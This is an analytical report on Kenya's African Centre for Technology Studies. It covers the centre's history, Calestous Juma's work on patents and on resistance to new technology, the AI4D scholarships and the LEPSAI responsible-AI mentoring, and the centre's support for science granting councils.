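# The African Centre for Technology Studies and Responsible AI Policy in Africa

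## What is the African Centre for Technology Studies, and what did its founder argue about new technology?

The African Centre for Technology Studies (ACTS) is a think tank in Kenya that studies how African countries can use science and technology for development, and advises their governments on it. Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar of technology policy, founded it in Nairobi in 1988. For most of its history it worked on patents, biotechnology, farming, energy and climate. Since about 2020 it has also worked on responsible AI, a term its main AI funders use for AI that is safe, inclusive, rights-based, ethical and sustainable. Much of that work is part of Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D), a programme funded by Canadian, Swedish and British aid. Since July 2025, ACTS has continued the work under the name ACTS AI Institute (TechAfrica News, 2025). AI remains a small part of what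 the centre does, accounting for three of the 30 projects active at the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (Onyango, Ouma and colleagues, 2025).

Article 3 of the centre's charter empowers it to train people, do research, give advice, and spread information on science and technology policy. One of the more specific duties ACTS lists under the same article is to follow international trends in science and technology, assess and forecast the effects of new technologies, and present policy options to the governments of African and other developing countries. This wording doesn't limit the centre to any one technology, so it could take up AI under its existing mandate.

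The African Centre for Technology Studies is easily confused with the African Technology Policy Studies Network (ATPS), which is also in Nairobi and works in the same field. They also share a funder, the International Development Research Centre (IDRC), Canada's public funder of research in developing countries. ATPS grew out of two research networks of the 1980s, one for eastern and southern Africa and one for western Africa. By 1994, according to ATPS, it had a secretariat inside an IDRC regional office. It has its own board, whose chairman, Crispus Kiamba, wrote in ATPS's *Technopolicy Newsletter 28th Issue* (2025).

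### Charter, council and money

ACTS calls itself intergovernmental, and the legal basis for this is real but modest. The governments of Kenya, Ghana, Malawi, Uganda and Malta have signed its charter. ACTS publishes that list, and Bugdahn's *ACTS*, an entry on a German research-cooperation portal, names the same five. The centre also has a host agreement with Kenya, a type of contract in which a state grants an international organisation legal standing in its territory.

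b2match's *African Centre for Technology Studies*, a profile on a networking site, gives a different list. It describes "representation" from Ghana (in the chair), Ethiopia, Malawi, Côte d'Ivoire, the United Kingdom and Sweden, along with three African regional bodies. This list omits Uganda and Malta but includes the United Kingdom and Sweden, which never signed the charter. The difference is probably that one list shows who signed the charter and the other shows who holds seats.

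Those seats are on the Governing Council, which oversees the centre and leaves daily management to an executive director. ACTS's *The Governing Council* lists 18 members, chaired by Alfred Oteng-Yeboah, a Ghanaian botanist. It gives each member's committee but does not identify the government, if any, that sent them. From outside, ACTS therefore looks much more like a research institute with an international charter than an assembly of states.

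The centre's executive director is Tom Ogada. He signed the 2025 annual report, and On Think Tanks, a database of policy institutes, already listed him as leader in 2021. Some reference entries still name Cosmas Ochieng, an earlier director, and tend to give an old address. In 2025 the centre moved its head office from a research campus in Nairobi to Konza Technopolis, the technology city that Kenya is building off the road to Mombasa.

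The centre is funded project by project. The partners and funders that Onyango and colleagues name for 2025 include IDRC, the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), the Wellcome Trust, the British Academy and UN Women. The centre has long relied on outside funders. A 1993 issue of its journal *Biopolicy International* acknowledged support from the Finnish, Swedish and Danish aid agencies as well as IDRC. At the end of 2025, climate had the most projects, with ten. Nine more fell under a programme on science and innovation policy, which includes work with science granting councils, the national public bodies that fund research and often advise governments on science policy. The centre had 74 staff in 2025, and its size depends on replacing projects as they end. In its annual report, it forecasts 27 projects for 2026 on one page and 24 on another, and calls for "diversified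 and longer-term funding".

### Patents and biosafety

Juma taught science in Mombasa, then worked as a science and environment journalist in Nairobi, before turning to policy research. He took a doctorate at the University of Sussex in 1987. He ran ACTS from its founding until 1995, according to the Times Higher Education obituary *Calestous Juma, 1953-2017* (2018). Pew Charitable Trusts' *Calestous Juma, Ph.D* calls the centre the first independent institution in Africa for policy research on environmental and technology issues.

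ACTS's best-known early work concerned patents. Under the law Kenya inherited from British rule, an inventor who wanted protection in Kenya had to get a patent in Britain and then register it in Nairobi. In 1989 it published *Innovation and Sovereignty: The Patent Debate in African Development*, by Juma and the legal scholar J. B. Ojwang, later a judge of Kenya's Supreme Court. Parliament adopted an Industrial Property Bill the same year, and early in 1990 Kenya set up its own patent office.

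ACTS counts Kenyan patent law among the policies its work has influenced. Biographical accounts of Juma go further and say he prepared policy papers for the government and drafted the bill himself. If they are right, the influence was about as direct as a think tank's can be, since Juma co-wrote the study and also wrote the law. Such influence is hard to repeat because it depended on one well-placed person. ACTS does not name the officials it worked with or the clauses it shaped, so outsiders can see the sequence of events but have to take the centre's word for the connection between them.

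The evidence for ACTS's influence is weaker on biosafety, the rules for testing, trading and releasing genetically modified organisms, though the centre claims influence across the whole continent. Pew Charitable Trusts list *Property Rights, Biotechnology and Genetic Resources* (1992) and *Coming to Life: Biotechnology in African Economic Recovery* (1995), both from the centre's press. Juma held positions of power only after he had left ACTS. From 1995 to 1998 he was executive secretary of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity, the treaty on conserving species and sharing the benefits of genetic resources. In 2005 he became co-chair of a panel that advised the African Union on biotechnology. It is fair to say that people and ideas from ACTS reached these negotiations, but what the centre itself changed in them is much less clear.

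CODESRIA, the pan-African council for social science research, gave ACTS its Justinian Rweyemamu Prize in 1991 for expanding the knowledge base for Africa's development. The list of policy successes, however, comes from ACTS itself and is out of date. A brochure by ACTS (2023) still describes the influence of its work "over the last quarter century", although the centre was 35 years old by then.

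### *Innovation and Its Enemies*

Juma moved to Harvard in 1998 and spent the rest of his career there, most of it as a professor at the Kennedy School of Government. His last book, *Innovation and Its Enemies: Why People Resist New Technologies*, came out in 2016. He said in the World Academy of Sciences' *Innovation and its enemies* that he wrote the book because very few new technologies are ever used. He thought they get stuck when the public stops discussing the problem a technology was meant to fix and starts arguing about the technology itself. The book covers nine such arguments, about coffee, the printing of the Koran, margarine, farm mechanisation, alternating current, mechanical refrigeration, recorded sound, transgenic crops and a genetically modified salmon.

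Juma told TWAS that people fear a new technology for what it may take from them, such as income, political power or a sense of who they are, rather than for its newness. Adam Thierer, who favours letting innovators proceed without prior permission, highlights in Technology Liberation Front's *Book Review* (2016) the weight Juma gives to two biases that strengthen this fear: status quo bias, the preference for things as they are, and loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size. In *Innovation and Its Enemies*, Juma (2016) grants that worries about morals, health and the environment are legitimate, but argues that unacknowledged economic worries often lie behind them. Tension rises when people expect a small group to collect the benefits while everyone else shares the risks.

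Fear of a new technology stops it only when somebody organises that fear, and in Juma's account this is usually an established industry or social order that stands to lose its position. Mechanical refrigeration alarmed the companies that cut and sold natural ice, and a debate about the safety of the new machines followed. American dairy producers were scattered and disorganised until margarine arrived as a cheap substitute for butter, and they built a lobby to fight it. In 1886 their campaign led Congress to tax margarine at two cents a pound and require its producers and sellers to buy licences. The federal tax lasted until 1950.

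Juma's answer to the risk that incumbents capture the rules was that institutions have to change along with the technology, though some of his readers concluded that there should be fewer rules. Cochrane, in *Thought Provokers*, quotes his finding from the refrigeration chapter that "regulation can serve as a stimulus for innovation", since new standards produced many of the advances that made home refrigerators safe. Bates (2016), reviewing the book on his blog, draws attention to another part of the remedy, which depends on companies as much as on the public: a controversial technology wins more local support when the business behind it makes room for local people to share in it.

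Coffee is the oldest of the nine cases and the one that reviewers retell most often. The plant came from the highlands of Ethiopia and crossed the Red Sea to Yemen, and from there the drink spread through the Arab world. Muslim authorities worried about its effect on the mind, and some imams ruled it forbidden. According to Meadow Party's summary, secular rulers worried that men who met in coffeehouses might begin to organise. In 1511 Khair Beg, the official in charge of the markets in Mecca, assembled jurists and physicians and banned the drink on their advice, but his superiors in Cairo soon relaxed the ban.

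Coffee met similar opposition when it reached Europe, though the stated reasons differed. Charles II of England ordered the coffeehouses closed in December 1675, saying that idle people spread false reports about his government there, but he backed down within days. Juma stresses that coffeehouses "served as secular forum for conversation" among people of every rank, which is why they caused alarm. The resistance was also commercial. The Cato Institute's reviewer of *Innovation and Its Enemies* had not known how much of it came from rent seeking, the use of political power to protect an income from competition. Coffee eventually won out over khat, the leaf that Yemenis chewed, and over chicory in England and Denmark, because people liked its effects.

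The coffee story has all the parts of the theory: an objection people could state in public (intoxication, impiety), an interest they mostly kept quiet about, and a rule that joined the two. It also has a happy ending, which makes the comparison with transgenic crops difficult.

Transgenic crops carry genes that scientists have moved into them from another organism. In Juma's account, the stated objections again concern nature, health and the environment, and financial concerns again underlie them. Cochrane notes that Juma covers the arguments for and against the crops, their effects on export markets and the difficulties regulators face. Restrictions again followed fear when Kenya banned imports of genetically modified food in 2012. Its cabinet lifted the ban only in 2022.

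The debate over transgenic seed is still unresolved, and Cochrane observes that the older cases are less contested precisely because their debates are over. The balance of power is also different. Kings and jurists opposed coffee, while traders and men who liked coffeehouse conversation supported it. With transgenic seed, some of the largest and best-organised companies in the business support the new technology, and many of the objectors are consumers and campaigners. A theory in which strong incumbents suppress weak newcomers therefore fits coffee better than transgenic seed.

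Juma firmly believed that African countries had more to lose by rejecting transgenic crops than by growing them. He reasoned that doing nothing also causes harm, which people forget because it falls on those who never got the better seed. This is a sound point about how to compare risks, but a government cannot use it, or the history of coffee, to work out how large the two risks are.

### Was he too kind to innovators?

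Reviewers mostly liked the book. Alex Trembath's *Change's Challengers*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology* in 2017, is the most searching response. Trembath worked at the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-technology environmental think tank in California that gave Juma an award the same year. He accepts that transgenic seed grows more food on less land, but he disputes the idea that resistance is only an obstacle. Most people now live far from where the things they use are made, and he thinks it both inevitable and appropriate for them to be sceptical of a technology that arrives without anyone asking them. He writes that opposition is sometimes even necessary, as when an innovation would profit a few at the expense of the many. He finds some support for this in Juma's own warning that producers who skip consultation risk collective action by consumers.

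A review of *Critical studies of innovation* (2018), a book unrelated to Juma's, describes "pro-innovation bias" as the assumption that innovation is always good and that more of it is better than less. It traces the term to Everett Rogers in 1962. Juma did not hold that view in so crude a form, and he said he wanted policies to reduce the harm that new technologies do as well as maximise their benefits, but his choice of cases leans that way. Seven of the nine are technologies that overcame resistance long ago, and nearly every reader will be glad that they did. None is like leaded petrol, where the people who raised the alarm were right and the industry spent decades denying it. A reader who learns about resistance only from coffee, refrigerators and recorded music will conclude that resisters are usually wrong. The sample cannot support that conclusion, though it can support the narrower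 claim that people often appeal to principles to protect their own interests.

They can be hidden on the innovator's side too, as in a case involving Juma himself. In December 2014 he published a paper called "Global Risks of Rejecting Agricultural Biotechnology" on the website of the Genetic Literacy Project. Ten months later Laura Krantz reported, in The Boston Globe's *Harvard professor failed to disclose connection* (2015), that the idea had come from Monsanto, the seed company. E-mails released through a public records request showed that Eric Sachs, Monsanto's head of regulatory policy and scientific affairs, wrote to Juma and eight other professors in August 2013 to propose a series of seven papers. He gave Juma a topic, a summary of what the paper might contain and a headline, "Consequences of Rejecting GM crops". A marketing company would then place the papers online and in the media.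 Sachs told the professors, "I am keenly aware that your independence and reputations must be protected." Juma's paper did not mention Monsanto's role.

Juma told the Globe that he had not been trying to hide anything and had treated the request like an invitation to speak at a conference, but added, "It may have been bad judgment on my part". On the day of the interview he also posted a reply, *Statement on Agricultural Biotechnology* (Juma, 2015). In it he points out that he had written on the subject since the 1980s, and that the article drew on his 2011 book *The New Harvest* and on his testimony to a committee of the US Congress in July 2014. He also says that nobody had ever paid him for such pieces and that he had sat on the boards of institutions that promote organic farming. The statement defends his independence from organisations of every kind and does not name Monsanto.

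The Kennedy School confirmed that Monsanto had not paid him for the article. The Harvard Crimson's *Prof Failed To Disclose Connection to Company in Paper* (2015) notes that the university's conflict-of-interest policy covered only financial conflicts, so it would not apply to an unpaid article.

The evidence suggests that Monsanto did not buy Juma's opinion. He had held it in print for years before Sachs wrote to him, and the company went to him because of it. Monsanto got a respected African scholar's name on a paper in its campaign, and readers had no way of knowing that the campaign existed. This matters a good deal by the standard of Juma's own book, which came out less than a year after the Globe's story. In it, he taught readers to look for the economic interest behind a public argument about risk, but he had left Monsanto's interest out of his paper. The episode does not refute his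 history of coffee or margarine, but it is a reason to read his chapter on transgenic crops as the work of an advocate, though a well-informed one who gave space to opposing arguments.

Juma wrote very little about AI. The abstract of *Innovation and Its Enemies* opens by noting that AI has revived an old debate about how technology affects employment, and it treats AI as one of many fields in which fast technical advance raises both hope and fear. It takes no position on how governments should regulate AI or whether AI will eliminate jobs. The chapters closest to the subject of automation are histories of farm machinery and recorded sound. Juma died in December 2017, more than two years before AI4D began in Africa, so the positions that ACTS has since taken on AI belong to his successors.

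## What does the centre do in the AI4D Africa programme?

ACTS began working on AI mainly as a grantee of AI4D, and in the programme it supports people who study or build AI. In the first phase it ran scholarships for African researchers. Since 2024 it has also organised mentoring to help teams with AI tools reach more users while still considering whom the tools could hurt.

### How AI4D is built

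IDRC and the Swedish International Development Cooperation Agency (Sida) began AI4D Africa in 2020 with CAD 20 million. Its three pillars were policy research, innovation and talent. According to IDRC's *Artificial Intelligence for Development*, the first phase supported three policy research hubs and three AI laboratories at public universities, and led to nearly 100 innovations.

IDRC awarded AI4D's policy grants, of CAD 300,000 to CAD 1.2 million each, through open competitions. *Meet the AI4D Africa partners leading policy research*, published by IDRC, lists the winners. The Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT), at Strathmore University in Kenya, received the grant for AI policy in Eastern Africa. Research ICT Africa, a South African think tank, received funding for Southern Africa and for an observatory on responsible AI. Niyel, an advocacy firm in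 Senegal, built a network for French-speaking countries, and the African Union's development agency worked on a model AI policy for governments. ACTS, which is also in Kenya, is not on the list, although it had advised governments on technology for three decades.

The innovation money went to research networks on five themes: climate, farming and food, education, gender equality, and sexual, reproductive and maternal health (IDRC, *Meet the AI4D Africa partners leading innovation research*). The talent pillar included a laboratory shared by two Tanzanian universities (IDRC, *Meet the AI4D Africa partners leading talent development*) and the scholarships at ACTS.

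IDRC announced a larger phase of the programme with the FCDO around the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. IDRC's *Combining forces for a new phase of AI for development* (2023) valued the partnership at nearly CAD 70 million. It has grown since. The FCDO's *Annual Review* (2025) puts the budget at £63.6 million from April 2024 to March 2029, and IDRC now gives a figure of more than CAD 100 million. Britain pays £53 million of the £63.6 million, and Sida is no longer a funder. The new phase has 12 university laboratories in 11 African countries and is expanding into Asia. It aims to get governments to adopt responsible AI policies and to bring useful AI tools to many more people. The grants to ACTS mostly serve the second aim.

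### The scholarships

When ACTS designed the scholarships, very few African universities offered a master's degree or doctorate in AI, though many computing departments had staff who could supervise one. ACTS gives this in *AI4D Africa* as its reason for supporting academics as well as students. ACTS's partners were Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana, Cheikh Anta Diop University in Senegal, Eduardo Mondlane University in Mozambique, the University of Cape Town's humanities institute HUMA, Linköping University in Sweden and the University of California. South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council was also a partner at the start.

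Applications opened on 31 March 2021. The call, ACTS's *AI4D PhD & Post-Doctoral Scholarship Program 2021-2024* (2021), invited registered PhD students, women from disadvantaged backgrounds, students from low-income countries, early career academics, postdoctoral fellows and senior scholars to apply. Awards ranged from $27,000 to $68,000 and could cover tuition, living costs, travel, research and equipment. Scholars also took five short courses on subjects such as AI ethics, gender and intellectual property. ACTS taught the course on doing AI research that influences policy.

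ACTS's *About AI4D Africa* sets out the planned numbers for three of these groups:

| Group | Planned awards | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Registered PhD students | 8 (4 women, 4 men) | Coursework and research proposal already finished; two years of support |
| Early career academics | 8 | Able to supervise master's and PhD students |
| Postdoctoral researchers | 4 | Women and people from disadvantaged countries; four master's places attached to each post |

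ACTS planned to award PhD places to four people in each of two years, judging only the quality of the candidates and their proposals. Because it had fixed the numbers of women and men in advance, they in effect competed separately. It reserved the postdoctoral posts partly because it expected trouble finding enough women among early career academics.

The plan adds up to 36 people, including 16 master's students, but the true total was probably higher. ACTS numbers its categories 1, 3 and 4, and the missing category 2 is probably the one for disadvantaged women and students from low-income countries. The count also leaves out senior scholars, and it does not show how many people took up their awards or finished their degrees. According to the FCDO, AI4D supported 19 graduate students, seven of them women, in the year to March 2025, but this figure covers the whole programme, not just ACTS's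 scholars.

The FCDO profiles two students whose work gives an idea of the research AI4D funds, though both came through other parts of the programme. James Bumba, a master's student at Makerere University in Uganda, used social and clinical data to train a model that predicts which women in antenatal care are at risk of miscarriage. Amina Salifu, a doctoral student at Kwame Nkrumah University, works on software that recognises accents.

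In July 2024 ACTS began a second round of scholarships, with a target of 20 women and people with disabilities from disadvantaged backgrounds, according to its *AI4D Innovation Pillar project*. AI4D also wants more scholars from linguistic minorities, as it explains in *Strengthening Capacity for Africa’s Next Generation of Responsible Artificial Intelligence Leaders*. None of the 19 students in the FCDO's count had a disability, so ACTS invited people with disabilities to apply for four PhD awards and three awards for early career academics. Few women with disabilities responded, and the scheme now assesses women and people with disabilities together. That should make the target easier to meet, but a single total could hide how few scholars have a disability.

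### Mentoring at LEPSAI

IDRC is giving ACTS CAD 1,977,900 over 48 months for a responsible AI lab called LEPSAI. According to IDRC's *Lab for the Ethics, Policy and Scaling of Responsible AI (LEPSAI)*, Africa has plenty of AI ideas and prototypes but needs more tools that solve problems at scale. The lab is supposed to mentor innovators, write a framework for responsible AI that fits African conditions, and study how scaling works. The grant is less than 2 per cent of the budget for AI4D's second phase, yet the FCDO calls the mentoring the programme's "primary mechanism" for scaling innovations responsibly.

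Scaling an AI tool is hard because it reaches people and places that its data did not cover. In *Scaling Responsible AI Solutions*, Howson (2024) gives the example of a system that learns to predict the weather from one region's records and then fails in a region with a different climate. Biases that hurt a few people in a trial can hurt many more when the tool is used more widely. A tool used in another country also comes under new laws, and it is often unclear which country's rules apply.

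Howson wrote the report for the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments that partnered with the OECD in 2024. GPAI designed a mentoring scheme in 2023 and added an African track in 2024 with IDRC funding. CEIMIA, a Montreal centre that supports GPAI's work, coordinated the track with Winston Ojenge of ACTS. Thirty-one African teams applied and 13 were accepted.

Each team had a lead mentor and supporting mentors, chosen for their knowledge of the field, and six formal sessions between June and November. In the early sessions they looked for the most pressing obstacle to scaling the tool responsibly. The team then wrote a frank description of its problems and a plan for solving one of them, with steps, a timetable and measures of progress. Afterwards a committee of GPAI experts was to check whether the team had carried out its plan.

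LEPSAI gives its mentors a tool from GIZ, the German development agency. The FCDO calls it an audit tool, but Martín Zamorano, González Vizuet and colleagues (2024) state in *Responsible AI Assessments* that using it is not a formal audit of any kind and does not guarantee that a product is legal. The assessment is a structured conversation that starts with a call to establish what the system does, followed by a longer session and then a report on risks and ways to reduce them. Questions about each stage of the system's life cover who might be affected, where bias could enter and whether the results are fair. The tool also includes statistical tests of the data and the model. Its principles come from UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics.

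GIZ tried the tool on seven projects in six African and Asian countries, including ones on landslide detection in Rwanda and cashew disease in Ghana. Most of the projects were still preparing their data, and most used supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled. Martín Zamorano and colleagues warn that nobody has yet established how well the tool's method works for generative AI. This matters for ACTS because about half of the 13 teams were building chatbots or other tools based on large language models. One of the seven trials involved chatbots in Kenya, but a single trial is weak evidence for using the tool on so many such projects.

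### BESHTE, a chatbot about HIV

One result of this process is BESHTE, a chatbot from the University of Embu in Kenya that encourages young people to test for HIV, learn their status and tell others about it. Adolescents and young adults account for 40 per cent of new infections in Kenya, and stigma keeps many of them away from clinics. The chatbot answers in English, Swahili and Sheng, the slang of young Kenyans. Computer scientists, mathematicians and a psychologist in private practice built it with a grant from AI4D's network on sexual, reproductive and maternal health. According to the FCDO, about 500 students in schools and universities had used it by April 2025.

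Its mentors were Julius Niyongabo, a lecturer in information technology in Burundi, and Shakira Babirye, a biostatistician in Uganda. Howson lists four problems that the team identified with them. The chatbot stored confidential health data that could leak. It was unusable for people who had no smartphone or spoke neither English nor Swahili, and for many people with impaired sight. Its answers depended on data that came largely from users and needed cleaning. The team also had no money to add more languages.

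The team planned to encrypt the data and to keep account names out of anything it used for retraining. Experts would review the chatbot's information. The team would use machine translation to put it into local languages such as Meru, with people correcting the results, and would add speech recognition later. The mentors advised the team to look for more funding because it was short of money.

These steps are sensible, and the privacy measures are essential for a service that holds information about who has HIV. But the published plan has nothing for people without smartphones, although an Ethiopian team in the same group planned a version that would work by text message. The chatbot is meant to get more people tested, but the plan doesn't include a way to check whether it does, and a count of 500 users would not show this.

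Other teams were less prepared. MboaLab in Cameroon, which was developing a health chatbot and a digital stethoscope, arrived with no privacy plan or procedure for patients' consent, and found that its data left out pregnant women. The best argument for mentoring is probably that it can catch such gaps before patients use a tool. GPAI intended the scheme for teams that had at least reached a pilot, but some had nothing to scale yet. A Nigerian team working on crop disease left with plans to build its first model within a year. Another Cameroonian team wanted to digitise town hall records but had no real records to train on, so it was using articles and books.

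The FCDO also reports that LEPSAI supported 13 African innovators. They are very probably the same 13 teams, since BESHTE is among the tools it names. The FCDO says in one passage that ACTS has supported them "with scaling", but elsewhere that no new innovation was ready to scale that year. The only tool it counts as already scaled is Jacaranda Health's messaging service for mothers, which AI4D had backed in its first phase. The figure of 13 therefore measures how many teams had mentors, not how many reached more users.

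Mentors and innovators had too little direct contact in this first round, so ACTS removed a layer between them for some of the teams. It announced a new round in April 2025 (ACTS, 2025), with mentors for gender and inclusion alongside those for responsible AI. AI4D's *Responsible AI Collaborators Initiative* describes the current arrangement, in which each innovator has one mentor of each kind and should meet them at least once a month. The mentors meet each other every quarter to discuss difficult cases. ACTS's *AI4D Innovation Pillar project* covers agriculture, health, education, climate and gender.

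### Money for scaling

In July 2025 LEPSAI opened the AI4D Innovation Scaling Challenge, which offered each winner USD 100,000 and up to 12 months of support. Applicants had to be based in sub-Saharan Africa and have a tool that people already used in real conditions. According to ACTS's *Call for Applications*, the priorities were education, climate, farming and food, and reducing inequality. Health was not a priority, so a tool like BESHTE would have had to qualify under reducing inequality. Applications closed on 4 September. ACTS's pages on the challenge do not list any winners.

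Applicants assessed their own tools for responsibility and readiness to scale. A third party would then assess the winners, with attention to gender equality and risk, and the winners would also get training and introductions to funders. A weakness of this order is that the independent assessment comes only after ACTS has chosen whom to fund.

A Nigerian organisation had built a careers service on models from OpenAI and on Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, and asked whether it could apply without having developed a model of its own. ACTS's *AI4D Innovation Scaling Challenge FAQs* says that it could. That is a practical answer, since few African start-ups can afford to train a large model. But a team that rents its model from an American company cannot inspect the training data or stop the company from changing the model, which limits what any mentor can help it fix.

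### The "Africanized" toolbox

LEPSAI is also supposed to produce its own guidance. *ACTS Launches Africa-Centered AI Institute to Drive Inclusive Innovation and Development* (Onyeagoro, 2025) quotes Ojenge as saying in July 2025 that ACTS was "already developing an Africanized scaling of responsible AI toolbox". According to iAfrica, he meant rules, ethics and standards that suit the continent's conditions. ACTS does not appear to have published the toolbox since then, and its mentors have been using the German tool and UNESCO's principles.

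ACTS argues that responsible AI in Africa must be "Afrocentric" and reflect African cultural and ethical values, but it does not say which values those are or where they conflict with UNESCO's. The idea is clearer in practice. AI4D criticises most frameworks for responsible AI for overlooking language, income, disability and poor infrastructure, and the teams' plans address these with consent forms in local languages, tools that work offline, and data from the people who will use the tools. Much of this would be just as useful in rural India. The German tool is also partly African, since experts from sub-Saharan Africa helped to write it, and four of the five trials that Martín Zamorano and colleagues name took place in African countries. To justify its name, the new toolbox will have to add something to what the mentors already have.

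### Evaluations and the question of who decides

In early 2024 IDRC commissioned the consultancy Genesis Analytics to evaluate AI4D's first phase. According to the FCDO, the evaluators praised the programme for investing early in African AI and championing ethical AI. They also wanted it to connect its grantees better with each other, governments and business. The FCDO lists the mentoring project at ACTS among the changes that followed.

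The FCDO gave the second phase an A+ in April 2025, for a year spent mostly on setting up projects. The grade is based on outputs such as publications, events and new laboratories. Support for scaling, which includes LEPSAI, had a weight of zero because the FCDO had set no targets for it. The officials who run the programme also led the review. The A+ is fair evidence that AI4D was delivering what it had planned, but not of how well the mentoring works. The FCDO admits that it knows of no research on how such mentoring works in practice, especially in Africa, and asks LEPSAI to record what it learns.

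This work also faces the political objection that foreign donors decide what African AI should be for. Howson recalls the charge of "digital colonialism" in academic writing, which holds that Africa supplies data and cheap labour to the AI industry and gets little of the value. Aid for African researchers is meant to correct this, but it can reproduce part of the problem if donors choose the research questions. Divine Fuh, the director of HUMA, said at the launch of the ACTS AI Institute that unless Africans ask what they want from AI, they will go on doing research that does not reflect people's everyday lives.

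The way AI4D is run partly supports the objection. Its highest body is a two-person executive committee, with one member from the FCDO and one from IDRC, that approves budgets and sets the direction. No African institution has a seat. Decisions in donor countries can also affect grantees for reasons unrelated to them. USAID was part of the group of funders around AI4D in 2023 but has since left. In Asia, new Canadian security rules may stop IDRC from funding researchers with ties to certain institutions.

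IDRC replies that the work is "homegrown" because it pays African institutions to find their own solutions and chose its policy and innovation partners in open competitions. At the launch, Gillian Dowie, who works on the programme at IDRC, said that its role was to support institutions in the region as they guide young people towards responsible AI. ACTS similarly promised that the institute's tools would fit local needs rather than being, in ScienceAfrica's words, "imposed from outside". The changes to the mentoring and the scholarships support this reply up to a point, because both followed complaints from a grantee. ACTS can evidently change how a scheme works, but the donors still decide whether it exists and how much money it gets.

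That money is not secure beyond March 2029. ICTworks, a website about technology in aid work, reports that the FCDO has set aside £70 million for its technology directorate over the three years from 2026, and that this is the only budget line for digital development in its aid plans. AI4D alone is a £53 million commitment over five years. Britain has also announced a new programme that builds on AI4D but aims to speed up scientific discovery, according to FCDO's *Launching AI for development science breakthroughs*. If British priorities shift towards scientific discovery, ACTS will need another funder for its mentors, or a different project.

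## How does the centre work with Africa's science granting councils, and where does AI come in?

Foreign donors control AI4D's budget, but African governments have their own science granting councils, such as Kenya's National Research Fund and Tanzania's Commission for Science and Technology, to decide which research to pay for. ACTS has spent several years helping these councils run competitions for research money. As far as the public record shows, none of that work has been specifically about AI.

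The councils' roles vary by country, but according to IDRC's *Science Granting Councils Initiative in sub-Saharan Africa*, they generally award grants and scholarships, set research agendas, issue research permits, draft science policy, advise governments and assess what publicly funded research has achieved.

Most of these jobs are relevant to AI. By deciding whether to make AI a priority, a council affects how easily AI researchers can get public grants at home. The council can also require grantees to get consent for the data they use, or to test a model for bias before anyone relies on it. A ministry writing rules for AI can ask the council for advice.

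Councils may also use AI in their own work. *Research Management in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 statement of principles for research funders, accepts that AI could speed up tasks such as finding expert reviewers and examining progress reports, if funders govern it rigorously. One risk is that a model trained on past funding decisions could favour the universities that have usually won grants.

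### From national priority to grant

The Science Granting Councils Initiative (SGCI) has worked since 2015 to strengthen these councils. IDRC, Sida, the FCDO, Norway's aid agency and the national research funders of South Africa and Germany supported its first decade, and the councils also contributed money. By September 2025 the initiative had supported 17 councils, according to IDRC's *Science partnerships at the forefront of Africa’s development*.

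SGCI relies on outside organisations, which it calls technical agencies, to train and advise the councils. It chose a consortium led by ACTS to help the councils fund and manage research projects. The other members are the Association of African Universities and Cheikh Anta Diop University in Senegal, which is also a partner in ACTS's AI scholarships. ACTS's *A new research initiative for Science Granting Councils* describes a three-year programme.

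The council starts a call for proposals by picking topics that fit its country's development plan and research priorities. The consortium helps the council adapt a draft research funding framework to its needs. It can then help write the call and the guidelines for reviewers, and organise workshops where researchers develop their proposals. The council usually convenes the review panel, and it sends the award letters. The consortium draws up a contract that the researchers, the council and the technical agency all sign. Once a project is running, the researchers report to the council first, and the council and the consortium monitor progress together. At the end, ACTS and its partners help turn the results into articles, books and policy briefs.

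The councils choose the projects, but within limits that the programme sets. Women must lead at least 30 per cent of the projects, and every project needs a contract signed by the technical agency. The consortium mostly adds skill in running competitions, along with an ACTS database of people who can review proposals on emerging technologies. The database could be valuable for AI, since a small council may have no staff who can tell a sound machine-learning proposal from one that is merely fashionable. ACTS does not say how many of the reviewers know about AI or how many councils have used them.

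According to ACTS's *Creating a transformative research-innovation paradigm for sustainability in Africa*, the councils chose 79 projects, though its subtotals of 66 national and 15 cross-border projects add up to 81. The programme paid out about US$1.25 million in 2023 and US$1.01 million in 2024, an average of less than US$29,000 per project over the two years. The councils themselves committed at least US$740,909, or 12 per cent of the budget, more than the 10 per cent most had promised. In 23 of the projects, researchers worked with companies, non-profit groups or other private partners, and people were adopting the results of six of those.

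### What the second phase produced

In March 2026 ACTS published *Advancing National Research Priorities through Strategic Funding* (Ouko, Ogada and colleagues, 2026), a review for IDRC of research that the councils had funded in SGCI's second phase. The review covers 12 countries from 2020 to 2023. These years overlap with those of the 79 projects, so the two sets of results may count some of the same work.

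The study is a desk review that extracts aims and reported results from project documents, national policies and publications, and compares the countries. It relies on the councils' summaries instead of the technical reports from individual projects, and warns that some data may have been lost as a result. It also states that it is not an impact assessment and does not credit any outcome to the funding alone.

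The message to the funder is much bolder: "The evidence confirms that the investment is both relevant and impactful." A desk review of the councils' own reports cannot confirm that. ACTS was not a neutral judge either. Ogada is its executive director, and the centre was one of three agencies that trained staff at Malawi's science commission during the phase.

Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The summary gives the number of students trained as "over 100" in one place and more than 120 in another, while the figures for individual countries add up to about 130, including 47 in Zambia. The summary also credits Senegal with more than 25 peer-reviewed publications, but the detailed results list only seven scientific articles. Rwanda's figure of more than 25 is the same throughout.

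All 12 councils funded work on agriculture. Tanzanian engineers designed a small refinery for sunflower oil, Ugandan researchers made four prototype animal feeds from crickets, and teams in Mozambique, Malawi and Zambia worked together on producing biogas from invasive plants. In Senegal, scientists set up a unit to track the genetics of hepatitis E. Most of the inventions were still at an early stage, and Ouko and colleagues say weak links with business were a main reason few had reached the market.

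Some of the most useful changes were in how governments fund research. Malawi's treasury released 291 million kwacha to a national science fund in 2021/22 and 450 million (roughly half a million US dollars) the year after. Rwanda's council raised more than a billion francs and set up a digital system for managing grants. SGCI may well have encouraged these steps, but the review's method cannot separate its influence from that of the governments.

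Ouko and colleagues also found that the projects matched national research priorities. This finding is weaker than it sounds because many of the priorities are broad. Botswana's, for example, include "sustainable socio-economic development", which would cover almost any project. Only five of the 12 countries had a formal list of priorities, while six relied on general science policies and Zambia worked from its development plans.

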